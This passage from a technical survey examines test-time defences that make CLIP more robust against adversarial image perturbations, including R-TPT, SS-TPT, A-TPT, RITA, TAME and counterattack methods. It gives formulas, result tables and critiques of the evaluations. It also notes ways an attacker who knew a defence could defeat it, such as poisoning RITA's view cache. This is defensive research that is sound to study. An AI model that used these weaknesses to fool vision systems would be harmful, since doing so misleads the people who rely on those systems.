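$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_k \bar p_k\log\bar p_k = -\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_k p_{i,k}\log\bar p_k .$$

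Each logarithm can be split as log p̄_k = log p_{i,k} − log(p_{i,k}/p̄_k). Substituting this separates the sum into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n H(p_i)}_{\text{pointwise entropy}} + \underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,\bar p)}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

The second part uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p_k log(p_k/q_k), which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. Minimising marginal entropy therefore makes each view's prediction more confident and pulls all the predictions towards their average.

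On a clean photograph the second effect is small, because the confident views mostly agree already. Under attack, CLIP usually gives a wrong answer for the unaugmented image with very high confidence, so confidence selection tends to keep that image and it distorts the average. The KL term then pulls the other views towards the wrong answer, including views in which cropping has weakened the perturbation and CLIP recognises the object. Sheng and colleagues drop the KL term and minimise only the pointwise entropy.

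A small example shows how this can reverse the direction of the tuning. Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and the right answer is B. The attacked image gives (0.98, 0.02), and one augmented view gives (0.3, 0.7). The average is (0.64, 0.36), so the attacked image determines which class leads. In nats, the unit for natural logarithms, the terms are:

| | Attacked image | Augmented view | Mean |
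|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.098 | 0.611 | 0.354 |
| KL divergence to the average | 0.360 | 0.238 | 0.299 |
| Sum | 0.458 | 0.849 | 0.653 |

The marginal entropy is 0.653 = 0.354 + 0.299. Now suppose, as a simplification, that tuning the prompt adds the same small amount s to the log-odds of class A for both images. The log-odds are log(a/(1−a)), where a is the probability of A. Let a_i be this probability for image i and ā the average. Each a_i then changes at the rate a_i(1−a_i), which is 0.0196 for the attacked image and 0.21 for the view. The gradient of the marginal entropy at s = 0 is

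$$\frac{dH(\bar p)}{ds} = \frac{0.0196+0.21}{2}\,\log\frac{0.36}{0.64} \approx -0.066.$$

The gradient is negative, so raising s lowers the entropy, and a descent step moves both predictions towards the wrong class A. The gradient of the pointwise entropy is

$$\frac{d}{ds}\,\frac12\sum_i H(p_i) = -\frac12\sum_i a_i(1-a_i)\log\frac{a_i}{1-a_i} \approx \frac{-0.076+0.178}{2} \approx +0.051.$$

Here a descent step lowers s and moves both predictions towards B. The KL term contributes the difference, −0.117, which reverses the sign.

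With pointwise entropy, the view at 70% prevails because it has more than twice as much influence on the gradient as the attacked image. The attacked image is at 98%, where the softmax is nearly flat, so a small change of prompt hardly alters its prediction or entropy. Marginal entropy instead pushes every view towards the class with the highest average probability.

This advantage disappears if two more selected views wrongly give (0.8, 0.2), because the pointwise gradient becomes −0.085 and the step goes towards A. When most of the selected views are wrong, both objectives usually reinforce the error. A less confident mistake on the attacked image can also send the step towards A, because a view's influence on the pointwise gradient is greatest when its leading class has a probability of about 82%. With the original two images, lowering the attacked one from 98% to 82% for class A changes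 the gradient from +0.051 to −0.023. PGD normally avoids this case because it pushes the loss as high as it can, but an attacker who knew about the objective could aim for it.

The example also assumes that the (0.3, 0.7) view passes confidence selection, which discards uncertain views. Real prompt tuning shifts different views by different amounts, and the gradients are more complicated with many classes. The calculation shows that dropping the KL term can help, but experiments are needed to determine whether it helps often enough to matter.

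### R-TPT step by step

R-TPT, short for robust test-time prompt tuning, needs only CLIP and a method of altering images. It works like this:

1. Make augmented views with AugMix, the same recipe that MEMO uses, for a total of 64 images including the original.
2. Classify all 64 and select those with low entropy.
3. Take one gradient step on the four vectors of the text prompt to lower the pointwise entropy of the selected views. The learning rate is 0.005, as in TPT.
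4. Compute a reliability score for each of the 64 images from its feature vector.
5. Average the predictions on all 64 images with the tuned prompt, giving more weight to the reliable ones, and return the leading class.

The reliability score r_i is the mean cosine similarity between an image's feature vector f_i and those of its K nearest neighbours among the other views, a set written N_i:

$$r_i = \frac1K\sum_{j\in\mathcal N_i}\cos(f_i,f_j)$$

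A softmax turns the scores into weights. Altering an attacked image weakens the perturbation, so the features of the altered views should lie close together near the right class, with the original as an outlier. A crop that shows only background should also have few close neighbours. When Sheng and colleagues plotted the weights for individual images, the attacked original had a weight close to zero, while a clean original had a higher one.

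The softmax in the published formula has no temperature, so it cannot produce such a difference. If the attacked image has a reliability of 0.6 and a typical view 0.8, a plain softmax gives the attacked image e^(−0.2), or about 82%, of the view's weight. With a temperature of 0.01, the value CLIP uses for its own predictions, the ratio would be e^(−20), or practically zero. The implementation presumably divides the scores by some small number before applying the softmax.

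The idea resembles the inlierness scores of MTA, the 2024 method that searches for the densest cluster of views, and has the same limit. A perturbation that survives cropping and distortion would move all the views together, so they would still be close neighbours and the wrong class would get the high weights.

### Results against plain averaging

Sheng and colleagues compared R-TPT with the following methods:

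- **Plain averaging** takes the mean of the predictions on all views, without tuning or weights.
- **C-TPT** is a variant of TPT that spreads out the text features to make CLIP's confidence match its accuracy better.
- **TPT and MTA** work as they did in the tests under natural shift.

The PGD attack ran for 7 steps at ε = 1/255 against ResNet-50, and for 100 steps at ε = 4/255 against ViT-B/16. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy:

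| | Eight datasets, ResNet-50 | Eight datasets, ViT-B/16 | ImageNet and four variants, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 53.2% / 2.4% | 61.4% / 3.0% | 44.2% / 0.3% |
| TPT | 55.2% / 3.6% | 62.2% / 2.9% | 47.2% / 0.7% |
| C-TPT | 54.8% / 2.7% | 61.9% / 3.0% | 46.2% / 0.4% |
| MTA | 54.1% / 30.6% | 62.3% / 30.0% | 47.1% / 20.3% |
| Plain averaging | 50.6% / 41.3% | 58.4% / 33.7% | 42.7% / 29.5% |
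| R-TPT | 53.7% / 45.8% | 61.1% / 41.2% | 47.1% / 35.4% |

TPT and C-TPT classify the attacked image, and their robust accuracy stays close to zero. The other three methods combine information from the views, and all of them reach at least 20%. R-TPT has the highest robust accuracy throughout, and its clean accuracy is close to or better than undefended CLIP's. On ImageNet itself, its accuracy under attack was 47.7%, compared with 40.1% for plain averaging and 0.1% for CLIP. With the larger ViT-L/14, R-TPT's mean over the eight datasets was 51.4%, compared with 44.8% for plain averaging.

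MTA beats plain averaging on clean images but does worse under attack in all three columns, possibly because it starts its search from the original image's features. That is a sensible starting point for a clean image, but a poor one when an attacker has moved those features.

The averages also combine very different results across datasets. With ViT-B/16, R-TPT's accuracy under attack was 82.0% on the everyday objects of Caltech101 but only 8.5% on the satellite images of EuroSAT. R-TPT also reduced clean accuracy on EuroSAT from 42.2% to 34.7%, and plain averaging reduced it to 28.2%. The altered views seem to be much harder for CLIP to recognise when the original is a satellite image.

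### How much of this comes from tuning

To separate the contributions, Sheng and colleagues switched the parts of R-TPT on and off with ResNet-50. Each cell again gives clean and robust accuracy:

| Averaging | Entropy minimisation | Eight datasets | ImageNet and four variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 53.2% / 2.4% | 44.2% / 0.3% |
| None | Yes | 55.2% / 3.6% | 47.2% / 0.7% |
| Equal weights | No | 50.6% / 41.3% | 42.7% / 29.5% |
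| Equal weights | Yes | 53.3% / 44.3% | 46.7% / 34.2% |
| Reliability weights | No | 51.6% / 44.3% | 44.8% / 33.4% |
| Reliability weights | Yes | 53.7% / 45.8% | 47.1% / 35.4% |

Most of R-TPT's robustness comes from averaging. On the eight datasets, R-TPT gains 43.4 points over CLIP, and plain averaging accounts for 38.9 of those points, about 90%. Adding reliability weights brings the gain to 41.9, and the gradient step adds the remaining 1.5. Without the weights, the gradient step adds more: 3.0 points on the eight datasets and 4.7 on the ImageNet sets.

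Tuning helps clean accuracy more than robustness. On the eight datasets, weighted averaging alone lowers clean accuracy by 1.6 points, and tuning then adds 2.1. On the ImageNet sets, tuning raises clean accuracy from 44.8% to 47.1%. A user who mainly wants resistance to this attack could skip tuning and lose little.

The table does not show that pointwise entropy is better than marginal entropy. The row for entropy minimisation without averaging matches all four results for TPT, which minimises marginal entropy. Sheng and colleagues may have reused TPT's results for this row, in which case the ablation does not test pointwise entropy without averaging. If they instead ran pointwise entropy separately and got the same accuracies to a tenth of a point, the choice of entropy made no difference without averaging. Either way, no row combines marginal entropy with averaging, so the experiment never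 compares the two objectives with everything else held constant.

This leaves the central argument for R-TPT's objective plausible but untested. Testing it would require a version of R-TPT that keeps the views, the weights and the final average but minimises marginal entropy. Removing the gradient step altogether lowers R-TPT's results by only 1.5 to 2 points, so this version could differ from R-TPT by at most a small amount, unless minimising marginal entropy was worse than taking no gradient step. Under natural shift, the two objectives gave almost identical results for MEMO.

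### The Aircraft rows

On one of the eight datasets, a collection of aircraft photographs, every method has the same accuracy with and without an attack, so the results cannot be right as measurements of robustness. For ResNet-50, both accuracies are 15.7% for CLIP, 18.1% for MTA and 17.5% for R-TPT. The same happens with both larger models.

The attack most likely never took effect, so the methods received the original photographs twice. A perturbation would normally change at least a few of the 3,333 predictions, especially for methods that alter the image at random. Other tests rule out the possibility that aircraft are unusually hard to attack. Wang and colleagues measured 0.0% accuracy for undefended CLIP on Aircraft under PGD at ε = 1/255. *A Provable Energy-Guided Test-Time Defense Boosting Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports in its supplement that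 an adversarially fine-tuned CLIP fell from 5.79% to 0.30% on the same dataset.

Leaving Aircraft out changes the averages but not the ranking. For ResNet-50, CLIP's average falls from 2.4% to 0.5% and TPT's from 3.6% to 1.7%. The stronger methods' averages rise because clean accuracy on Aircraft was low, with plain averaging going from 41.3% to 44.8% and R-TPT from 45.8% to 49.9%. For ViT-B/16, all the robust accuracy of CLIP, TPT and C-TPT comes from Aircraft, and they have 0.0% on the other seven datasets.

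### Attacks on undefended CLIP

Sheng and colleagues computed all their attacks on CLIP before any test-time adaptation and then gave the images to each defended system, so every robust accuracy in their tables is for a defence-unaware attack. They argue that real attackers depend on public models and "have no idea about the victim model's algorithm", an assumption that conflicts with Kerckhoffs' principle.

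They tried other attacks besides PGD, but only in this same way. On photographs of flowers, the results were:

| | Fast gradient sign | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 4.8% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Plain averaging | 46.6% | 50.1% | 52.2% |
| R-TPT | 49.2% | 51.6% | 54.7% |

The three attacks rank in reverse order on the defended systems, so the attack that damages CLIP least damages them most. Xie and colleagues found the same pattern for random padding in 2017 and attributed it to overfitting. EOT later reduced that defence's accuracy to 0.0%. The pattern shows that these attacks are a poor guide to the worst case, though it doesn't prove that R-TPT would fail in the same way.

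Sheng and colleagues also varied the attacker's text prompt, from "a photo of a" to "a toy" and "art of the". R-TPT still outperformed the other methods on a dataset of textures. Changing the prompt makes the attacker slightly less informed, so the test provides little evidence about how R-TPT performs against an attacker who knows more.

The benefit of the test-time method TPT depends on the model under attack. Sheng and colleagues tested a ViT-B/32 version of CLIP trained with TeCoA, a form of adversarial fine-tuning. Attacking it directly at ε = 4/255 cut its accuracy over the eight datasets from 33.4% to 13.1%. On the same network, TPT raised robust accuracy to 17.1%, MTA to 18.4%, plain averaging to 19.8% and R-TPT to 21.7%, though R-TPT lowered clean accuracy to 30.9%. TPT's gain of 4.0 points, compared with almost nothing on ordinary CLIP, fits the explanation that entropy minimisation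 works better from a robust starting point, as it did in TAPT.

A separate comparison with training-time defences uses the same TeCoA network and attack budget. Clean accuracy is again 33.4%, but robust accuracy is 32.2%. Sheng and colleagues most likely made the adversarial images with ordinary CLIP and then passed them to TeCoA, for which the perturbations were poorly suited. R-TPT, running on ordinary ViT-B/32, had a robust accuracy of 36.6%, and FARE, a fine-tuning method that needs no labels, had 40.3%.

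These three figures do not rank the defences by robustness. TeCoA's 32.2% is far above the 13.1% it scores under a direct attack, and FARE's figure is probably inflated too. R-TPT was tested on images made to attack its own static model, which is a harder test than TeCoA's, but the attack did not account for R-TPT's tuning, views or weights. A fair comparison would attack each complete system separately.

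## Choosing and weighting the views, and what they cost, 2026

A prompt-tuning defence depends heavily on its augmented views. Hai, Wang and Wei (2026) argue in *Towards Fine-Grained Robustness* that random alterations do particular harm on fine-grained tasks, where a small detail separates similar classes such as species or car models. For example, a random crop of a bird may leave out the head when only the shape of the bill distinguishes two species.

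Selecting views by confidence is unreliable under attack, because it tends to keep the original input, which the model confidently misclassifies. *SS-TPT* (Kim and Um, 2026) compared several reference predictions for the other views to follow during tuning. Using the most confident view as the reference worked worst, even compared with picking a view at random.

Three defences from ICML 2026, SS-TPT, A-TPT and RITA, are meant to choose or weight views by a better measure than confidence. TAME, from May 2026, changes the prompt instead. All four still use entropy at some stage to select views, and their main tests use attacks that don't take the defence into account.

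### SS-TPT: stable and typical views

SS-TPT gives each view x_i two scores. For the first, stability, it makes a slightly altered copy of the view, rotated by up to 5°, shifted by up to 4% and rescaled by up to 8%, sometimes with a little blur, noise or colour change. It then compares CLIP's predictions p_i and p̃_i on the two versions:

$$S_i^{\text{stab}} = \frac{1}{\mathrm{JS}(p_i,\tilde p_i)+\eta}$$

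JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the mean KL divergence of the two predictions from their midpoint, and η is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Ordinary attacks are fragile, so attacked views tend to score low. Augmentations that move the pixels matter most, as in the 2017 tests of random resizing. Without rotation, shifting and rescaling, robust accuracy on Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects, fell from 81.0% to 77.2%. Leaving out colour changes, blur or noise lowered it by at most 1.3 points.

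The second score, suitability, is high when a view's feature vector f_i, scaled to length 1, lies close to those of the other views:

$$S_i^{\text{suit}} = \frac{1}{\operatorname{mean}_{j\ne i}\|f_i-f_j\|^2+\eta}, \qquad \|f_i-f_j\|^2 = 2-2\cos(f_i,f_j)$$

The second equation shows that ranking the views by suitability gives the same order as ranking them by mean cosine similarity. Suitability is therefore closely related to R-TPT's reliability score, which uses only the nearest neighbours.

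SS-TPT rescales each score so that the lowest value is 0 and the highest is 1, and combines the two into weights:

$$w_i \propto \exp\!\Big(\frac{0.4\,\bar S_i^{\text{suit}}+0.6\,\bar S_i^{\text{stab}}}{0.25}\Big)$$

A view that is best on both scores gets e⁴ (about 55) times the weight of one that is worst on both. In Kim and Um's examples, the original image scores close to zero when it has been attacked and highest when it is unaltered.

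The weights enter the defence twice. During tuning, they define a reference prediction for each view, averaged over the other views, and SS-TPT takes one gradient step to lower

$$\frac1{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\Big[H(p_i)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_i\,\big\|\,\hat p^{(-i)}\big)\Big], \qquad \hat p^{(-i)}=\frac{\sum_{j\ne i}w_j\,p_j}{\sum_{j\ne i}w_j}.$$

B contains the three views with the lowest entropy, and λ is 1. The loss restores the KL term that R-TPT had removed, but pulls each view towards the views with high weights. If the reference were the equal-weight average of the views in B, the loss would be marginal entropy again, but Kim and Um found that weighted references worked better. SS-TPT's final prediction is the weighted average over all the views, using the tuned prompt.

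With the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, ε = 1/255 and 15 augmented views plus the original, SS-TPT's robust accuracy averaged 46.8% over ten specialised datasets, against 40.4% for R-TPT and 34.2% for plain averaging. Its clean accuracy was 55.1%, just below undefended CLIP's 55.8%. Kim and Um also switched off the two uses of the weights:

| KL term in tuning | Weighted prediction | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
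|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 53.8% | 40.8% |
| Yes | No | 54.0% | 42.0% |
| No | Yes | 54.2% | 45.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 55.1% | 46.8% |

The weighted prediction accounts for most of the gain. On its own it adds 4.7 points, compared with 1.2 for the KL term.

Stability adds little when there are many views, since suitability alone reaches 46.3%, but it is essential when there is only one augmented view. The distance between two images is the same in both directions, so suitability doesn't show which one the attacker altered, and the weights depend on stability alone. In this setting, SS-TPT had a robust accuracy of 25.8%, compared with 10.1% for R-TPT.

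Both scores, like R-TPT's reliability weights, fail when the corrupted views agree with each other. Kim and Um call such cases rare, but an attacker who knew how the scores worked could try to create them.

### A-TPT: protecting the object

A-TPT, a method from Hai and colleagues, estimates which parts of the image matter and alters those parts less to avoid damaging the object.

The estimate uses the attention inside CLIP's vision transformer, which controls how much information each image patch passes on to the others. An existing technique weights these attention values by the gradient of a class score, but under attack it produces scattered, isolated peaks. A-TPT uses a different weight. For a patch with internal vector T_j and class score S, it is proportional to

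$$\max\big(0,\ \langle T_j,\nabla_{T_j}S\rangle\big),$$

a rough measure of how much the patch contributes to the score. Combining the attention of the last two layers then gives a smoother map.

For each view, A-TPT starts from a mildly altered image b_i, made by flipping and centre-cropping, and mixes in a strongly altered version a_i made with AugMix:

$$x_i = (1-m)\odot b_i + m\odot a_i$$

The mixing strength m is lower where attention is high, so the object stays mostly intact while the background changes. This also preserves more of the attacker's changes to the object, so the defence must rely more on flipping and cropping to disrupt them.

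A-TPT tunes the prompt on the low-entropy views and weights their predictions by how smooth their attention maps are. It measures smoothness by total variation (TV), the sum of the absolute differences in attention between neighbouring patches, and gives each view a weight proportional to exp(−TV). For example, a row of four patches with attention 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 has a TV of 0.3. If the same values alternate, the TV is 0.9, and the weight falls by a factor of e^0.6, or about 1.8. Hai and colleagues found that fragmented maps often came from views that showed only background or were heavily corrupted by the alterations.

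At ε = 4/255, A-TPT averaged 45.7% robust accuracy over eight datasets with ViT-B/16, compared with 39.9% for R-TPT. With ViT-B/32, A-TPT averaged 40.3% and R-TPT 35.3%. The largest gain with ViT-B/16 was on pet breeds, from 60.2% to 70.5%. On ImageNet and its four variants, tested with ResNet-50, A-TPT was only 0.4 points ahead. This may be because fine details matter less on those datasets, or because the attention map suits a convolutional network less well.

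The R-TPT average of 39.9% is lower than the 41.2% that Sheng and colleagues published for the same model and budget. The aircraft photographs account for the difference. R-TPT's accuracy on them here falls from 23.9% on clean images to 13.2% under attack, and undefended CLIP's falls to 0.0%. This supports the suspicion that the attack on these photographs never took effect in the original test.

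The ablation starts from prompt tuning with a plain average over the selected views, which gives 31.8%. Adding only the smoothness weights raises this to 38.1%, adding only the attention-guided views raises it to 41.6%, and adding both raises it to 45.7%. Nearly all of the combined gain depends on the new attention map, since the two components together reach only 32.3% with the older one.

### RITA: comparing sets of views with sets of prompts

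In *Robustifying Vision-Language Models via Test-Time Prompt Adaptation*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object to judging each view separately by the model's confidence on it. Their method, RITA, compares the full set of views with several text prompts for each class.

The comparison uses optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. Each of N views supplies a share 1/N, each of a class's M prompts must receive a share 1/M, and moving a share from a view to a prompt costs more the less similar their features are. If f_n is the feature vector of view n and t_{k,m} that of prompt m for class k, the distance to the class is

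$$d_k=\min_{T\ge0}\sum_{n,m}T_{nm}\big(1-\cos(f_n,t_{k,m})\big),\qquad \sum_m T_{nm}=\tfrac1N,\quad \sum_n T_{nm}=\tfrac1M.$$

T_nm is the amount moved from view n to prompt m. RITA adds a small entropy term, which speeds up the calculation, and favours the class with the smallest distance.

With one prompt per class, only one transport plan is possible, and RITA would simply average the similarities over the views, with d_k equal to 1 minus that average. Its default of four prompts changes this because each prompt has to receive a quarter of the total, so a class scores well only if all of its prompts match some of the views. The attacked image still supplies its full share of 1/N, however poorly it fits.

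The results are correspondingly close to those of plain averaging. At ε = 1/255, robust accuracy over eight datasets was:

| | Plain averaging | R-TPT | RITA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 48.3% | 47.9% | 49.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 51.6% | 50.5% | 52.7% |

RITA gains 1.8 and 2.2 points over R-TPT, but only 1.4 and 1.1 over averaging. Unlike R-TPT, it also uses class descriptions written by a large language model. Zhu and colleagues omit these descriptions for sketches and for satellite images with ViT-B/16, but their component ablation does not measure the descriptions' contribution.

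RITA also caches confident views from earlier test images, sorted by predicted class, and adds the distance to these views to d_k. The benefit of the cache is uncertain. In the ablation with ViT-B/32, it raises robust accuracy on the eight datasets from 49.4% to 55.0%, but the main results give 49.7% for the same complete method. If 49.7% is right, the cache adds 0.3 points, close to the 0.4 points it adds on ImageNet. The main results also list 53.2% clean accuracy for undefended ViT-B/16, the figure other papers report for ResNet-50.

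The cache makes each prediction depend on earlier images. An attacker could try to fill it with misleading views, much as Wu and colleagues used malicious images to corrupt a batch's statistics.

### TAME: a mixture of prompts

TAME replaces TAPT's single prompt with a mixture of five expert prompts P^1, …, P^5. The small network that mixes them, the router, computes weights π_e(x), which sum to 1, from the image's patch vectors. CLIP then uses the mixed prompt

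$$\tilde P(x)=\sum_{e=1}^{5}\pi_e(x)\,P^e.$$

At test time, one gradient step adjusts both the experts and the router.

Wang and colleagues report that TAME reaches 51.6% average robust accuracy with ViT-B/16 on eleven datasets under PGD at ε = 1/255, compared with 48.1% for TAPT and 48.9% for R-TPT. The gain over TAPT is much larger on ImageNet, which also supplied the experts' training images, than on the other datasets. Accuracy rises from 50.0% to 61.7% on ImageNet and from 47.9% to 50.5% on average across the other ten. Under AutoAttack, TAME leads TAPT by 0.3 points on average, but is slightly behind when ImageNet is excluded.

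The ablations cover only ImageNet, which supplied the training images. Robust accuracy was 51.2% with one expert, 60.6% with three and 61.7% with five, but at most 59.7% with seven or nine. A mixture of experts therefore helps on ImageNet, but these tests do not show whether it also causes the smaller gains on other datasets.

Feature alignment contributed far more than entropy minimisation. The result was 25.3% with neither, 30.5% with entropy minimisation alone, 57.6% with alignment alone and 61.7% with both. In TAPT's ablation, entropy minimisation had been the more useful of the two, so which one helps more seems to depend on the prompts and training.

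### Where the time goes

The new defences and R-TPT process between 16 and 256 images for every test image, and most of them also take a gradient step. The table gives the running times with the robust accuracy on the dataset in brackets:

| Defence | Images processed | GPU | Time per test image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-TPT | 64 | RTX 3090 | 0.58 s | 41.0% (UCF101) |
| R-TPT | 16 | RTX 3090 | 0.20 s | 40.0% (UCF101) |
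| R-TPT | 64 | A100 | 1.67 s | 79.8% (Caltech101) |
| SS-TPT | 16 | A100 | 0.74 s | 81.0% (Caltech101) |
| A-TPT | 64 | RTX 4090 | 2.71 s | 70.5% (Pets) |
| A-TPT | 32 | RTX 4090 | 1.07 s | 70.1% (Pets) |
| A-TPT | 16 | RTX 4090 | 0.53 s | 69.8% (Pets) |

The count for SS-TPT leaves out the extra copies the method makes to measure stability. RITA took 1.76 s, about as long as R-TPT in the same test (1.70 s). TAME processes 256 images and adds up to 0.17 s on an H200, a much faster GPU.

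Running times from different papers are hard to compare. R-TPT took 0.58 s in one test and 1.67 s in another, even though the second test used a more powerful GPU. A 2026 comparison on an RTX 4090 gives about 0.176 s for R-TPT and 0.0034 s for plain CLIP, which makes R-TPT about 52 times slower. In Kim and Um's tests, R-TPT is only four times slower because plain CLIP takes 0.43 s. Most of that 0.43 s is probably fixed overhead, such as loading the image and preparing the class texts.

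Subtracting this 0.43 s gives a better idea of how long the defences themselves take. R-TPT then takes 1.24 s and SS-TPT 0.31 s, a four-to-one ratio that matches the ratio of their view counts. SS-TPT saves time by using fewer views. Each view probably takes at least as long as in R-TPT, because CLIP also has to encode the altered copy.

Most of R-TPT's extra time goes into creating and encoding the views. Plain averaging over 64 views, without tuning, took 1.38 s on Caltech101. This is 0.95 s more than CLIP, or about three quarters of the time R-TPT adds. The extra time works out to 15 ms per view, several times what the RTX 4090 needs for a complete CLIP prediction, so creating the views may take longer than encoding them.

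The backward pass seems to take little time by comparison. TPT, which also takes a gradient step, needed only 0.07 s more than plain averaging. This is surprising because MTA and Zero had run about three and ten times as fast as TPT by skipping that step. The number of classes may explain part of the difference. The gradient has to pass through the text encoder for one sentence per class, so the step takes much longer with ImageNet's 1,000 classes than with Caltech101's roughly 100, while the time spent on the views stays the same. None of the four papers reports a separate time for the backward pass.

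Prompt tuning has a clearer effect on memory. With 16 images, plain averaging used 941 MB, barely more than CLIP's 893 MB, but TPT, R-TPT and SS-TPT all used 2,355 MB. The intermediate results that the text encoder must keep for the backward pass are a more likely cause of the increase than the optimiser's stored values, the explanation Kim and Um give. The optimiser tracks only four prompt vectors, which take up a few kilobytes.

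Using fewer views reduces robustness by widely varying amounts. Going from 64 images to 16 lowered R-TPT's accuracy by one point on UCF101, a human-action dataset, and A-TPT's by 0.7 points on Pets. In Kim and Um's tests with ResNet-50, however, R-TPT's accuracy fell from 79.8% to 69.3% on Caltech101 and from 33.5% to 27.1% on textures. The model or the attack may account for the difference, since the UCF101 result probably comes from ViT-B/32 at ε = 4/255. Hai and colleagues list the same 41.0% accuracy for that setting.

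SS-TPT's advantage over R-TPT is largest when there are few views. With 64 images each, SS-TPT scores 81.2% to R-TPT's 79.8% on Caltech101, and 33.8% to 33.5% on textures. Over the seven specialised datasets other than Aircraft, SS-TPT averages 50.4%, compared with R-TPT's published 49.9%. Better weighting therefore mainly lets a defender reach about the same robustness with a quarter of the views.

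## Correcting the image or its features without tuning a prompt, 2025 to 2026

Tuning the prompt takes time and memory, and in R-TPT it added little robustness. From 2025, several groups corrected the attacked image, or the feature vector that CLIP computes from it, without tuning the prompt. Most also added a gate, which is a test for whether an image looks attacked and needs correcting. They mainly evaluated their defences against attacks computed on undefended CLIP.

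### False stability and the counterattack

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, noticed that weak random noise has unusually little effect on the features of attacked images. Let f(x) be the feature vector of image x, and n random noise of up to 4/255 per pixel value. They measured how far the noise moves the features, relative to their length:

$$D(x)=\frac{\|f(x+n)-f(x)\|}{\|f(x)\|}$$

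This drift was smaller on average for attacked images than for clean ones, an effect they call false stability. They attribute it to PGD moving the image along the direction in which the features respond most strongly, since random noise has almost no component in that direction. This explanation is incomplete, because random noise has almost no component in that direction for a clean image either. The features of an attacked image would have to respond less to most other directions too, and the argument doesn't show why they should.

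Their defence, test-time counterattack (TTC), perturbs the image a second time to push its features away from where the attack left them:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 4/255}\ \|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|$$

The objective comes from an earlier attack on CLIP that needs no labels. TTC works as follows:

1. Add random noise within the budget. Without it the distance would be zero, and its gradient would give no direction to move in.
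2. Compute the drift D(x). If it is 0.2 or more, treat the image as clean and classify the noisy copy.
3. Otherwise, take two PGD steps that increase the distance.
4. Average the starting noise and the perturbations after each step, giving each one e² times the weight of the one before. The last perturbation gets 87% of the weight.
5. Add this average to the image and classify the result.

Step 3 would itself be an attack on a clean image, so TTC depends on its gate. Xing and colleagues chose its threshold using only clean images.

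They tested TTC on 16 datasets with PGD-10 at ε = 1/255, using the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP. TTE is the average over nine flipped and cropped views, and PMG-AFT is a form of adversarial fine-tuning:

| | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.5% | 2.7% |
| Random noise of up to 4/255 | 61.6% | 3.9% |
| Hedge Defense | 56.6% | 13.8% |
| TTE | 61.8% | 33.3% |
| TTC | 59.8% | 39.2% |
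| PMG-AFT | 42.3% | 28.8% |

TTC's effect on clean accuracy varied widely between datasets, which the average does not show. On CIFAR-10, TTC and random noise had the same clean accuracy, 81.2%, so the gate apparently let almost every clean image through. On ImageNet, TTC lowered clean accuracy from 59.7% to 49.4%. With the five steps that Xing and colleagues used against attacks at 4/255, it fell to 34.0%.

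The right number of steps depends on the attacker's budget, which the defender doesn't know. Too few steps leave a strong attack in place, and too many damage the image. Xing and colleagues recommend at most three steps when the budget is unknown.

The objective also rewards any movement away from the current features, including movement towards a different wrong class. Later defences use altered copies of the image to find a better direction.

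### Stronger noise reverses the effect

False stability holds only for weak noise. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Beyond False Stability*, gradually increased the noise on eight specialised datasets. Attacked images drifted slightly less than clean ones under weak noise, but much further under strong noise. Gaussian noise, colour changes and geometric transformations produced the same pattern.

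In their interpretation, an attack places the features in a small, fragile region away from those of natural images. Weak noise leaves them inside this region, while strong noise pushes them out and back towards the features of clean images with similar noise. The difference largely disappears in adversarially trained versions of CLIP, which fits this interpretation.

Strong noise is therefore a better basis for a gate, since it separates the two groups more widely. It also works as a crude defence. Random noise of up to 4/255 gave almost no protection, but noise of up to 48/255 restored much of the accuracy on attacked images, with some loss of accuracy on clean ones.

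### Counterattacks on several views

Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, criticise TTC for relying on the attacked image alone and for counterattacking either fully or not at all. Their method, MAC, makes several altered copies of the image by shifting, rotating, recolouring, blurring or adding noise. It runs a counterattack on the original and every copy.

MAC sets the strength of each counterattack separately. It alters view v_i once more, using a random transformation T, and measures how far the features move:

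$$d_i=\frac{\|f(T(v_i))-f(v_i)\|}{\|f(v_i)\|},\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(d_i-b)/c}}$$

The weight w_i multiplies the counterattack perturbation for that view. The counterattack has half its full strength when d_i equals the constant b, and the constant c sets how gradually the strength changes with d_i. A view gets 12% of the full perturbation when its d_i is 2c below b, and 88% when it is 2c above. Finally, MAC averages the class similarities over all the counterattacked views.

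TTC counterattacks when the drift is small, whereas MAC counterattacks more strongly when the drift is large. The two rules are compatible because MAC's transformations disturb the image much more than weak noise does. Kim and Um found that the average d_i on ImageNet rose steadily with the attacker's budget.

The views don't guide each other during the optimisation, although the paper describes the counterattack as guided by multiple views. The objective is the square root of the summed squared distances, one for each view, so its gradient for any one view points in the same direction as if that view were optimised alone. The views are combined only in the final average.

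On Caltech101, under a 100-step PGD attack at ε = 4/255, MAC's accuracy was 80.6% and TTC's was 26.3%. Their clean accuracy was almost the same, at 90.9% and 90.5%. MAC does less well against weak attacks, probably because its weights treat weakly attacked images much like clean ones. In a later comparison over 12 datasets, its robust accuracy at ε = 1/255 was 23.7%, below TTC's 32.4%.

### Moving the features past an average

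A counterattack has to backpropagate through the image encoder. Correcting the feature vector directly takes only forward passes. Tong and colleagues introduced a method of this kind, AOM, in 2025. Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, describe it as follows. AOM adds Gaussian noise to M copies of the image and averages their feature vectors into an anchor. It then moves the original feature vector f towards the anchor and beyond it:

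$$\tilde f = f+\alpha\,(\text{anchor}-f),\qquad \text{anchor}=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M f(x+\sigma\eta_i)$$

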